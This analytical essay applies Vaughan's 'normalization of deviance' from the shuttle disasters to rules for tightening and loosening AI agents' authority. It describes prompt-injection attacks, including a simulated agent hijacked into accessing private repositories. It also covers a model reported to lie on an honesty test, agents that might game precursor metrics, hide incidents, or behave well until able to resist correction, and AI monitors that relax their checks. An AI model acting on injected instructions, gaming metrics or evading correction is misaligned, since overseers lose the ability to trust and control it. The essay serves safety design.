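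NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return, killing seven people. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but foam had been hitting it since the first flight, and managers had come to see this as a repair problem. In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that foam strikes and O-ring erosion both looked normal to insiders because every mission had anomalies. She testified before the board that investigated Columbia and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*.

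### Was it a mistake or a choice?

Feynman compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is no reason to feel safer about the second. Vaughan replies that nobody at NASA thought they were gambling. The phrase "acceptable risk" shocked Feynman, but it also appeared in the charts for other shuttle parts, because a NASA procedure written before the first flight required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable. Over 700 parts had the same criticality rating as the booster joints.

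This reply is convincing about motives, but it doesn't show that the analysis was sound. Feynman complained that the engineers did not understand why erosion varied so much, and a procedure for accepting risks doesn't explain that variation. Sincere belief also makes the problem harder to fix, because replacing dishonest managers with honest ones would not have stopped the drift.

Vaughan's claim that NASA followed its own rules is weaker in places. She describes a launch constraint as a demand for extra review, and a waiver as the proper record of that review. But the Presidential Commission quotes a 1980 NASA letter that kept a constraint in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Nobody could conclude that about O-ring erosion, because it kept happening. NASA's rules also required managers to report constraints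 to a higher level, and they did not report the O-ring constraint.

She also says that the commission misrepresented a 1977 memo by the NASA engineer Leon Ray, who had called making *no change* to the joint "unacceptable" but had not condemned the design itself. The commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes the memo correctly. It also describes a 1979 memo, written by Ray and signed by his superior, that called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable".

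Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects on moral grounds that calling the launch a mistake hides a series of choices. NASA chose the booster design that its evaluators had ranked last of four on engineering, cut its safety staff, flew without an escape system, and did not tell the crew about the O-rings. An organization that put safety first would have decided differently each time, so the disaster was not inevitable. Boisjoly reacted similarly, telling Vaughan "You make us sound like puppets" when he read her manuscript.

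Much of Allinson's evidence comes from Vaughan's own book, and the two agree on most of the facts. They disagree about whether a cultural explanation excuses the people involved. It need not, because people can be responsible for letting a standard slip even if each step seemed reasonable to them. But Allinson's remedy, making safety the overriding priority, would not have been enough at the lower levels, where engineers believed their tests had already shown the joint to be safe.

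### When is a near miss reassuring?

Shuttle flights with eroded O-rings were near misses, and people tend to find near misses reassuring. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed this in experiments published in 2008. In one, participants judged a manager whose decisions were always the same but whose space mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and well above the one who failed. In another, participants chose whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a storm that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although everyone had the same information about the odds.

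In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, the effect depended on how people understood the near miss. They took fewer precautions when they saw it as a disaster avoided, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

Being reassured was an error in the rover game, because a few lucky escapes don't change known odds. Real operators usually have to estimate the odds, and then a near miss carries two pieces of information. It shows that the precursor, the event that can lead to harm, does occur, and it shows that the precursor does not always end in harm. The estimated harm rate is the product of the two:

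harm rate = how often the precursor occurs × how often it leads to harm

Whether the estimated risk rises or falls depends on what the operators already knew. Suppose they know from long experience that a precursor occurs on 30% of flights, but have no idea how often one leads to disaster. They start with a uniform prior for that probability, which averages 50%, so their initial estimate is a 15% chance of disaster per flight. If they then see seven precursors and no disaster, their estimate of the chance that a precursor leads to disaster falls to 1 in 9. The estimated risk per flight drops to about 3%, so they are right to feel safer.

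Suppose instead that, like NASA, they did not expect the precursor. They put its rate at 1%, give that estimate the weight of only ten earlier flights, and keep the uniform prior for the second factor. Their initial estimate of the risk of disaster is 0.5%. After 23 flights with seven precursors and no disaster, the first factor rises to about 22% and the second again falls to 1 in 9. The product is 2.4%, so their estimate of the risk has grown almost fivefold even though every flight returned safely.

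The calculation assumes that every precursor is equally likely to lead to harm. The spring-back tests suggested that this was wrong, because a ring surviving erosion at 70°F was not evidence of how a ring would perform at 31°F. A near miss is also more informative when operators know what prevented the harm. If a backup prevented the harm and will work the same way next time, the event was a successful test of the backup. NASA kept crediting the backup ring in this way after its own engineers had established that it might not seal.

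### A rule that loosens until something breaks

Limits can also loosen when there are no warnings to misread. Suppose the operators of the server agent double its cap after every 10,000 decisions without harm. The agent starts by imitating the administrators, who cause harm once in a million decisions. Its harm rate then rises in proportion to the cap.

In the first period, the expected number of harms is 0.01. It then doubles each time, so over six periods the total is

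0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 0.63

The probability of completing all six periods without harm is e^(−0.63), or about 53%. After those 60,000 clean decisions the cap is 64, so the agent may cause harm 64 times as often as when it started. One more clean period raises the cap to 128, which pushes the harm rate above the operators' tolerance of 1 in 10,000. The probability of reaching that point without any harm is 28%.

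The record barely supports these increases. To keep the risk at its original level, the operators would need evidence that the base harm rate was 64 times lower than they had thought. Six clean periods are less than twice as likely under a base rate ten times lower than under the original one.

Starting with a safer system does not solve the problem. The table shows when the first harm becomes more likely than not, and how dangerous the agent is by then.

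| Harm rate at the start | Period in which the first harm becomes more likely than not | Harm rate in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3rd | 1 in 25,000 |
| 1 in a million | 7th | 1 in 16,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10th | 1 in 20,000 |

A rule that loosens limits after each quiet review period will keep loosening them until harm is frequent enough to show up within a single period. The length of that period therefore determines the final harm rate, regardless of how much harm the operators would tolerate. A system that starts out a hundred times safer ends up about as dangerous, but takes longer to get there.

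William Starbuck and Frances Milliken described this process in their 1988 analysis of Challenger, subtitled "Fine-tuning the odds until something breaks". They argued that repeated success leads managers to see safety margins as waste and to trim them a little at a time. This often works, and an organization that never trimmed anything would be too expensive to run. But managers who trim a margin without knowing its size may discover how large it was only after they have used it up.

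The doubling rule assumes that operators stop at the first harm, so in that respect it is more disciplined than NASA was. It also leaves out warning signs that come before a harm. The shuttle's engineers had seven flights with damaged joints, which could have led them to stop before anyone died. The server operators get no such warning before the records disappear.

### Drift in the use of AI agents

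The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI in December 2025, focusing mainly on prompt injection. In this attack, an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, email or document. No known defence is fully reliable, but companies increasingly let agents act on untrusted text without a person checking. Rehberger argues that they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, endorses the argument and wonders whether anyone will take prompt injection seriously before it causes a loss that makes headlines.

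A clean record is weaker evidence of safety for prompt injection than for the shuttle's O-rings in one way, because gas tested the O-ring joints on every flight, while a year without prompt injection may only mean that nobody tried hard. Attackers also have more reason to try as agents gain access to more valuable things, so the clean record comes from a period when the danger was lower. However, Rehberger argues from observation in his essay and does not measure how far companies have relaxed their checks.

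In February 2026, Anthropic published measurements from its coding agent, Claude Code. In about 20% of sessions, new users let the agent work without approving each action, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

The first finding looks like drift, but the second suggests that at least some people had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That could be an improvement, since people who approve hundreds of harmless requests soon stop reading them. The figures also compare different people, and those who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to keep using it. Either way, one person's experience can't justify much trust when harms are rare, because 750 sessions without a disaster rule out only rates above 1 in 250 sessions.

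### Changes to developers' safety commitments

AI developers also set their own limits in published frameworks that list the capabilities or test results that would require stronger safeguards. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes four cases in which the watchdog group The Midas Project says a company changed or failed to meet such a commitment.

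Like the server operators' cap, such a limit depends on a tolerance for harm and an estimated harm rate. Developers can loosen it by lowering the estimate, which has to rest on evidence about harm. They can also loosen it without such evidence if they accept more harm, or if they leave both numbers unchanged and decide that the limit does not apply to the case at hand.

Anthropic's case mostly reflects a change in what the company was prepared to tolerate. In February 2026, it dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not meet certain safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a further reason. He said the policy created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant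 capabilities, because crossing a threshold would have had such serious consequences for the company. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under that pressure.

Karnofsky's point applies to any adaptive budget. If a bad result would stop the work, the people who estimate the harm rate have a reason to prefer a good one, and a stricter limit strengthens that reason. Thiokol's request to close the O-ring problem while engineers were still working on it shows what such pressure can lead people to do. But removing the rule would not remove all the pressure, because some of it comes from what an organization loses by stopping, and nobody would then have to stop when the estimate is bad.

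Two other companies argued that a limit did not apply. In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying the rule was not meant for coding models. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the framework.

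Google's defence was the only one of the four that relied on evidence about risk. In February 2026 it released an upgraded version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the upgrade ran on the older model and that the existing safety evaluations still applied. It later added that it had run further evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation, and Gallagher infers that the upgrade had been running on this new model. If so, Google's first defence relied on safety evaluations of a different version.

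In Gallagher's account, none of the companies defended its decision by pointing to a quiet period. These cases are therefore better evidence of competitive pressure than of normalization in Vaughan's sense, although the two can reinforce each other. When nothing has gone wrong, a company can easily see how much a limit delays releases, but it can't point to a harm that the limit prevented.

Relaxing a limit can be reasonable. If the server operators raise the cap from 1 to 10 after 300,000 clean decisions, and have checked that they would have noticed a harm, they are following the evidence. If they raise it after 10,000 because a rival's agent frees more disk space, they have raised their tolerance for risk, and it would be more honest to say so.

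Habit is harder to recognize, because people who have drifted usually also believe they are following the evidence. One way to tell is to ask what result would have led them to keep the old limit or tighten it. NASA took a flight without erosion as evidence that the latest fix had worked, and a flight with erosion as evidence that the joint could tolerate it. Since either result led to the same decision, the flights no longer tested whether the joint was safe.

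## Which rules for tightening and loosening hold up?

A rule that fixes the response before the result arrives makes it harder for an organization to drift. Factories, airlines and large websites use such rules, with numerical triggers for tightening and loosening a limit. The rules work by counting events that happen often enough to measure.

### Three established schemes

A factory that buys parts in batches usually inspects a sample from each batch. ISO 2859-1, the international standard for this practice, has three levels of inspection. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the rules for switching between them.

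| Move | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive batches rejected |
| Tightened to normal | 5 consecutive batches accepted |
| Tightened to stopping altogether | 5 batches rejected while on tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | Switching score of at least 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 batch rejected |

Suppose a buyer tolerates an average of 1% defective parts, samples 125 from each batch and rejects the batch if four or more are defective. A supplier with a defect rate of exactly 1% has about 4% of its batches rejected, so a single rejection may be bad luck. The probability of two or more rejections in five batches is only 1.3% at that defect rate, but 98% if the rate rises to 4%.

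Loosening takes longer because the supplier needs ten very good batches in a row. Each batch adds 3 to the switching score only if it would also have passed the next stricter limit; otherwise the score returns to zero. According to ISO (1999), tightening protects the consumer, while reduced inspection is an incentive that the responsible authority may grant or withhold. Reduced inspection cuts the sample from 125 parts to 50 but leaves the required quality unchanged. Quality Magazine explains that the 2026 edition adds a further reward, skip-lot inspection, in which the buyer leaves some batches unchecked.

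Airliners need a different approach because crashes are too rare to judge safety by. Until 1985, US rules kept most twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case an engine failed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then began to approve routes farther from airports under a scheme called ETOPS. Approval depends on how often crews have to shut down an engine in flight.

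| Maximum flying time from an airport | Highest shutdown rate for approving an aircraft type | Rate above which an airline must investigate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An engine shutdown is a precursor to a crash, and far more common than one. A twin-engine aircraft is in serious trouble if the second engine fails before it can land. If engines fail independently at a rate r per hour, the chance of this per flight hour is about

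2 × r² × hours to the nearest airport

At the 120-minute threshold, the calculated risk of a double engine failure is 2 × 0.00005² × 2, or 1 in 100 million per flight hour. Airlines would need about 300 million flight hours without a double failure to demonstrate that directly. The FAA normally requires 250,000 engine hours from a type that qualifies on its service record. Engines at the threshold rate would shut down about 12 times in that period, which is enough to estimate the shutdown rate. At the 180-minute threshold, the calculated risk falls to about 1 in 400 million, so an aircraft may fly further from an airport only if its engines are reliable enough to more than offset the risk added by the distance.

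The formula fails if one cause stops both engines. The FAA therefore restricts maintenance on both engines during the same visit, but it can't remove every shared cause. In August 2001, an Air Transat A330 on an ETOPS route lost both engines over the Atlantic after a fuel leak and glided to the Azores.

If a software service aims to answer 99.9% of requests correctly over four weeks and receives 10 million, its error budget is 10,000 failures. Under an example policy that Google publishes, a team may keep releasing changes while it has budget left. Once it has exceeded the budget, it may release only security and other urgent fixes until the service is back within its target. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, suggests limiting coding agents' autonomy in a similar way, by counting the error budget they consume alongside money and reviewers' time, but gives no thresholds and reports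 no test.

An error budget is a poor guide to rare disasters because it counts every failure the same. In this example, a request that deletes the only copy of the customer records uses one ten-thousandth of the budget, the same as a page that fails to load.

### Proposals for AI agents

Several 2026 proposals adjust an AI agent's authority while it works. They mostly limit permissions rather than the strength of selection, but they need the same kinds of rules for tightening and loosening.

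*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a scheme in which an agent starts with a few permissions and temporarily leases others by drawing on a budget. Powerful permissions use up more of the budget per minute, as do repeated requests and combinations close to a forbidden one. All leases end if the budget reaches zero. In the paper's example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. The refill depends only on time, so neither a clean record nor a harmful incident changes the rate.

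Parkinson and colleagues prove that the authority an agent holds above its baseline, added up over time, can't exceed the initial budget plus refills and any top-ups the owner approves. The proof assumes that every route to a resource passes through the system that issues permissions. With their illustrative numbers, the limit is 7,800 unit-minutes a day, enough to hold five read permissions around the clock. In a simulated attack, an agent following hidden instructions gained access to eight private code repositories before its budget ran out. It couldn't publish their contents because a separate rule banned that combination of permissions outright. They acknowledge that the budget limits exposure but not harm, since an agent can disclose a secret in seconds.

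*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) limits an agent's risky actions with a reserve like an insurer's. Before each one, the system calculates a cautious upper estimate of the loss the action could add, compared with a safe alternative such as logging the request. If the reserve covers the estimate, the agent may act and the system deducts the full estimate, with no refund if nothing goes wrong. This avoids the earlier error of deducting only observed harm.

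If the chances that the individual estimates are too low add up to at most 5%, then with at least 95% probability the total loss never exceeds the total deducted. This condition is hard to meet. If 100 actions share the 5% equally, each estimate can have at most a 0.05% chance of being too low, and conformal calibration needs at least 1,999 past cases to support that.

Chen replayed 360 recorded runs of database agents with different reserves. With a reserve of 6,250 units, the average loss was $227 and no run included a destructive action. With 6,500 units, 53% of runs included one and the average loss was $947, close to the $1,075 average without a gate. Deleting a table requires about 6,400 units, so a 4% larger reserve led to about four times the loss. The guarantee held in both cases because it limits loss to what the operators set aside, but it doesn't determine how much they should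 set aside.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) instead ties an agent's authority to the evidence supporting it, and distinguishes evidence that is still valid from evidence that applies to the present situation. Tests of a trading agent in calm markets remain valid during a crash but no longer apply, so the agent's authority shrinks even though the agent has not changed. Its authority can recover when evidence applies again. Each change in authority also cancels approvals issued under the old level, which stops a queued trade from going through later. Shajari tested these responses in one trading prototype with a simulated broker, which showed that the rules run as designed but not that they prevent harm.

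In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose allowing an agent to act only when its estimated ability to act correctly exceeds an estimate of unobserved risk by some margin. Their automatic controller may tighten thresholds or stop the agent, but only a person may loosen the thresholds. They describe their main theorem as weak, since it shows that the controller always has a permitted option only because stopping is always permitted. They report no quantitative test.

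The learning algorithm that chooses their design's thresholds for detecting unusual behaviour could also undermine its caution. The algorithm gets 1.5 points for a correct alarm, 0.5 for correctly staying silent, −1 for a missed anomaly and −2 for a false alarm. They call this conservative, but with those rewards an alarm scores better on average only if an anomaly is more likely than not, so an action with a 40% chance of being harmful would go ahead.

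| Proposal | What tightens the limit | What loosens it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson and colleagues | Lease expiry, an empty budget, repeated requests | Time; the owner's approval for more | Proof under assumptions; illustrative simulation |
| Chen | Each priced action | A larger reserve | Proof under assumptions; replays and live runs |
| Shajari | Evidence that expires or stops applying | New or restored evidence | Tests of one prototype |
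| Marín and Chaudhary | Rising estimated risk | A person's decision | Weak theorem; worked examples |

None of these proposals allows a quiet period alone to raise an agent's maximum permitted authority. Under Shajari's scheme, a quiet period could help an agent regain authority below that maximum, but only if the operators' policy allows it to count as evidence for current conditions.

### Which design choices are justified?

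The evidence supports tightening quickly and loosening slowly, because one harm changes an estimated harm rate far more than one clean decision does. But the rule also needs the right trigger for tightening. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that gives an agent one of six levels of authority based on a readiness score between roughly 0 and 1. Authority falls at once if the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single step, and rises one level after three consecutive scores comfortably above the current level. They compared this rule with a symmetric one that needs three scores to move in either direction.

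After a sudden decline, the fast rule cut authority immediately and the symmetric rule took two steps longer. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps, the fast rule reacted in only four of the simulated runs, because no single drop was large enough. It left the agent with too much authority for about 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the degraded phase, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. A rule that lowers authority whenever the score is below what the current level requires would not miss gradual declines in this way. The shuttle's O-ring limit also moved in small steps, and a trigger based on sudden changes would have missed most of them.

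Severe harms need their own budgets. If one budget covers all harms, an agent can cause a disaster while staying within an allowance meant for many small errors, as some of Chen's database agents did once the reserve was large enough. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue for stricter limits on tasks with irreversible effects, such as deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

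Averaging measures of different dangers causes the same problem. Marín and Chaudhary work through an example of a lending agent that rejects one group of applicants more and more often. Their overall index averages this disparity with two measures that stay healthy, and it predicts trouble after about 1,200 more decisions. At the rate they assume, disparity alone would exceed its limit after only about 180. They note that the index is slow to reflect a single failing measure, and they also monitor each measure separately.

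A ceiling that no clean record can raise protects against mistakes in all the other rules. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, prove a simple version. The user fixes a set of permitted effects, B. The system may give the agent any part of B according to its performance, but only a new grant from the user can enlarge B. If the system checks every action and never underestimates its effects, then

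actual effects ⊆ effects checked ⊆ active authority ⊆ B

so nothing the agent does can fall outside B. For the server agent, the operators could simply leave customer records out of B. This is better than estimating how rarely the agent will delete them, as long as the system can tell records from disposable files and the job does not require changing records.

Zhang and Zhang add that evidence an agent can produce itself should not count towards the security guarantee. An agent with something to gain could pass a thousand easy tests. Even evidence the agent hasn't gamed should count only where the harm could have occurred. Suppose the server agent makes 10,000 decisions without causing harm, and 500 of them involve live records. By the rule of three, these results rule out harm rates above 3 in 10,000 for the same mix of work. For decisions that involve live records, they rule out only rates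 above 6 in 1,000, which is the relevant limit if the agent moves to a job managing databases.

Permissions should also expire. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 44 of 695 cases as overextended authority, in which an agent kept using a permission after the reason for it had changed. Zhang and Zhang propose that whoever grants authority list the changes under which it stays valid. A new model, a new tool or a move from testing to deployment would suspend the grant unless that change is listed. Their argument is theoretical, but the earlier calculations for new versions suggest the same conclusion.

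Expiry is a serious drawback when the evidence takes long to collect. If the server agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, it needs 30 days to collect the 300,000 clean decisions that support a cap of 10. If its developer replaces the model every 60 days, each model spends half its deployment imitating administrators. The operators will be tempted to carry the old record over to the new model unless they can find evidence that accumulates faster.

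Fixing the criteria for loosening in advance leaves less room for such temptation. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) sets some of the rules in advance. It gives each of an agent's skills one of four levels of autonomy, lets an automatic controller lower the level after a severe failure, and allows only a person to raise it. But it doesn't specify how results should otherwise affect the level, so a manager under pressure can raise it and find a reason afterward.

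Letting another AI system decide when to tighten or loosen the budget may not help. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often AI agents chose to pay to check a teammate's work. The more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% once the teammate had a good record. A monitor that behaves this way will check less after a quiet period, whatever the written rule requires.

### Three rules for the server agent

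Suppose the server agent makes 100,000 decisions, with a review after every 10,000. At a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the operators accept up to 10 expected harms over the whole run. Assume the worst case, in which the harm rate is the cap times the base harm rate. The operators could follow one of three rules:

- **Fixed cap.** The cap stays at 10, or at the 100 that the original guess of 1 in a million would justify.
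- **Doubling.** The cap starts at 1 and doubles after each period without harm, as in the earlier example. After a period with harm it now returns to 1.
- **Precursor.** The cap changes according to how often the agent deletes live records by mistake, whether or not a backup can restore them.

The precursor rule estimates how often a harm will occur from the rates of the two failures that together cause it. Administrators delete live records by mistake in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, and 1% of backups don't work, so they lose the only copy once in a million decisions. The operators don't know either rate at the start. They test 1,000 backups, find 10 that fail, and calculate a 95% upper limit of 1.7% on the backup failure rate. After each period, they calculate an upper limit on the rate of mistaken deletions, multiply the two limits, and set the next cap so that the estimated harm rate will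 equal the tolerance.

In the first period, the agent imitates administrators and makes about one mistaken deletion in 10,000 decisions. The upper limit on the rate of mistaken deletions is then 4.7 in 10,000. Multiplying that by 1.7% gives a harm rate of about 1 in 124,000, which supports a cap of 12. Without precursors, the same 10,000 decisions would be too few to show that even imitation is safe enough. At a cap of 12, the agent makes about 12 mistaken deletions per period, which allows a cap of 36. The cap then settles at about 45, because more frequent deletions leave no room for a further increase.

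The table also covers a case where mistaken deletions are ten times as common, making the base harm rate 1 in 100,000. Gain is the average improvement over imitation, measured in standard deviations of the score and assuming scores are normally distributed. The figures for the precursor rule assume that each period has the expected number of deletions.

| Rule | Harms at a base rate of 1 in a million | Gain | Harms at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 | Gain |
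|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Fixed cap of 100 | 10 | 2.7 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Doubling | 1.6 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Precursor | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

If the guess of 1 in a million is right, a fixed cap of 10 is both less harmful and more useful than doubling. Harm grows in proportion to the cap, while each doubling of the cap adds less to the score than the one before. When a rule swings between 1 and a few hundred, its high caps therefore cause proportionally more harm but raise the score only a little.

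If the guess is ten times too low, the fixed cap of 100 causes ten times the harm the operators accept, and nothing in the rule corrects it. Doubling corrects itself, but only by causing harm. The precursor rule settles at a cap of 4 instead of 45 and causes about as much harm as before. It causes slightly less harm than doubling and gains about 40% more. It also keeps the harm rate below the tolerance in every period, whereas doubling exceeds the tolerance whenever a run of luck lasts long enough.

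When the guess is right, a fixed cap of 36 would cause the same 3.6 harms as the precursor rule and gain 2.3 instead of 2.1, so operators who know the base harm rate have no reason to adapt. The precursor rule is for operators who don't know that rate but can observe the steps that lead to harm. In practice, they would also need upper limits that remain valid over repeated reviews, which would lower the caps somewhat.

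### Excess caution and false alarms

Tight limits also do damage. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, agents that kept checking everything were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust. People also get around limits that interrupt them too often. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, a rate at which the requests hardly work as a check.

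Systems should ask people for approval less often and about more important things. In the simulated attack on the code repositories, the system combined 22 requests into one, so the owner saw an agent asking for access to 22 private repositories to summarize a list of issues. Most people would notice that, but they might have approved the same requests one at a time.

False alarms are a bigger problem for rules that loosen slowly. Suppose 5% of reviews produce a false alarm, and each alarm tightens the cap until ten reviews in a row have been clean. Even if nothing is wrong, the agent then has its full cap only 60% of the time (0.95^10). Reducing false alarms to 1% raises this to 90%.

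Operators could instead shorten the wait, which is safe if they can find out what caused the alarm. They can restore the cap at once if a sensor was broken, but not if the alarm is unexplained. People under pressure may find an innocent explanation every time, as NASA did with the O-rings, so someone who does not benefit from the higher cap should decide whether the explanation is good enough.

### When precursors lose their link to harm

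A precursor is useful only while it leads to harm about as often as it did before. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel found that the company had taken its falling personal injury rate as a sign that the plant was safe. But slips and falls have different causes from explosions, and preventing them did little to keep flammable liquid inside the equipment.

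Optimization can break the link by itself. Suppose that deleting records that have no working backup frees the most space, because no other copy remains. As the cap rises, the agent deletes such records more often but makes recoverable deletions no more often than administrators do. The operators still see about one mistaken deletion in each of the first two periods, so their rule multiplies the cap by 12 each time. In the third period, with no earlier warning from the precursor count, the cap is about 150 and the agent destroys irreplaceable records in 1.5 of every 10,000 decisions, which is above the tolerance.

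The operators could test backups of the records the agent tries to delete, instead of a random sample, so that they would see the failure rate rise. They could also limit the cap with a ceiling that precursor counts can't raise. With a ceiling of 50, the harm rate in this example would never exceed 1 in 20,000. The operators would still need an estimate of the base harm rate made without the precursor, because the ceiling depends on it.

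ETOPS has an advantage here because no optimization process pushes engines toward failing together. If operators keep selecting versions of an optimizing system that produce fewer recorded precursors, the system can end up avoiding whatever they measure, even without any intention to deceive.

### The incentive to hide incidents

If every reported mistake tightens the cap, the people who rely on the agent lose something each time they report one, so they have an incentive not to. An agent that has learned to value its authority would have the same incentive. When a request is garbled, Chen deducts from the reserve the largest amount that any plausible reading would require, so an agent can't avoid the deduction by being unclear. Parkinson and colleagues want the system that issues permissions to use its own records to explain each request to the owner, because hidden instructions may control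 what the agent says about it.

Counting precursors also makes it harder for people to hide incidents. Under a rule based only on harm, a month with no reports is what everyone hopes for, and nobody can tell whether it was safe or unreported. At a cap of 45, the server operators expect about 45 mistaken deletions per period. If none are recorded, the most likely explanations are that the agent has changed or that someone has stopped recording, and either is a reason not to raise the cap. The same applies to a sudden fall from 45 to 10. This reasoning works only where operators have a reliable estimate of the expected count from an earlier period or an independent audit.

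Operators can also give people less reason to hide their mistakes by investigating honest reports and reserving automatic penalties for concealed incidents. Some incentive to hide them remains, because the cap still has to fall when the evidence requires it.

### Do smaller incidents give enough warning?

Some people think adaptive limits need no elaborate precursors, because serious accidents rarely come without smaller ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an insurance company, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the related argument in 2023 that releasing AI systems gradually lets people and institutions learn from experience while the stakes are still fairly low.

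This argument has some merit. The shuttle's O-rings showed signs of trouble before Challenger, and AI companies learned about weaknesses in their test environments from intrusions that, by their own account, did little damage. In both cases the information was available before a worse outcome, but it could help only if someone acted on it.

Critics of Heinrich's ratio reply that it lumps together accidents with different causes, as BP's injury figures did. A large number of small incidents is weak evidence about a disaster with a different cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, raised a more fundamental objection in 2022. He argued that a system able to cause human extinction would allow no second attempt, so methods developed on weaker systems would have to work the first time they were used on a dangerous one. If such a system also behaved well until it was strong enough to resist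 correction, developers would have no smaller incidents to learn from.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether small and large harms develop through the same steps, which operators can check for particular harms. Mistaken deletions and lost records share every step except the last, so one is good evidence about the other. But nobody has established which smaller events would come before an agent manipulates its own score or conceals its aims, or how often they would do so. Operators who loosen a cap because they have seen no such events are assuming there would be a precursor, though they haven't identified one.
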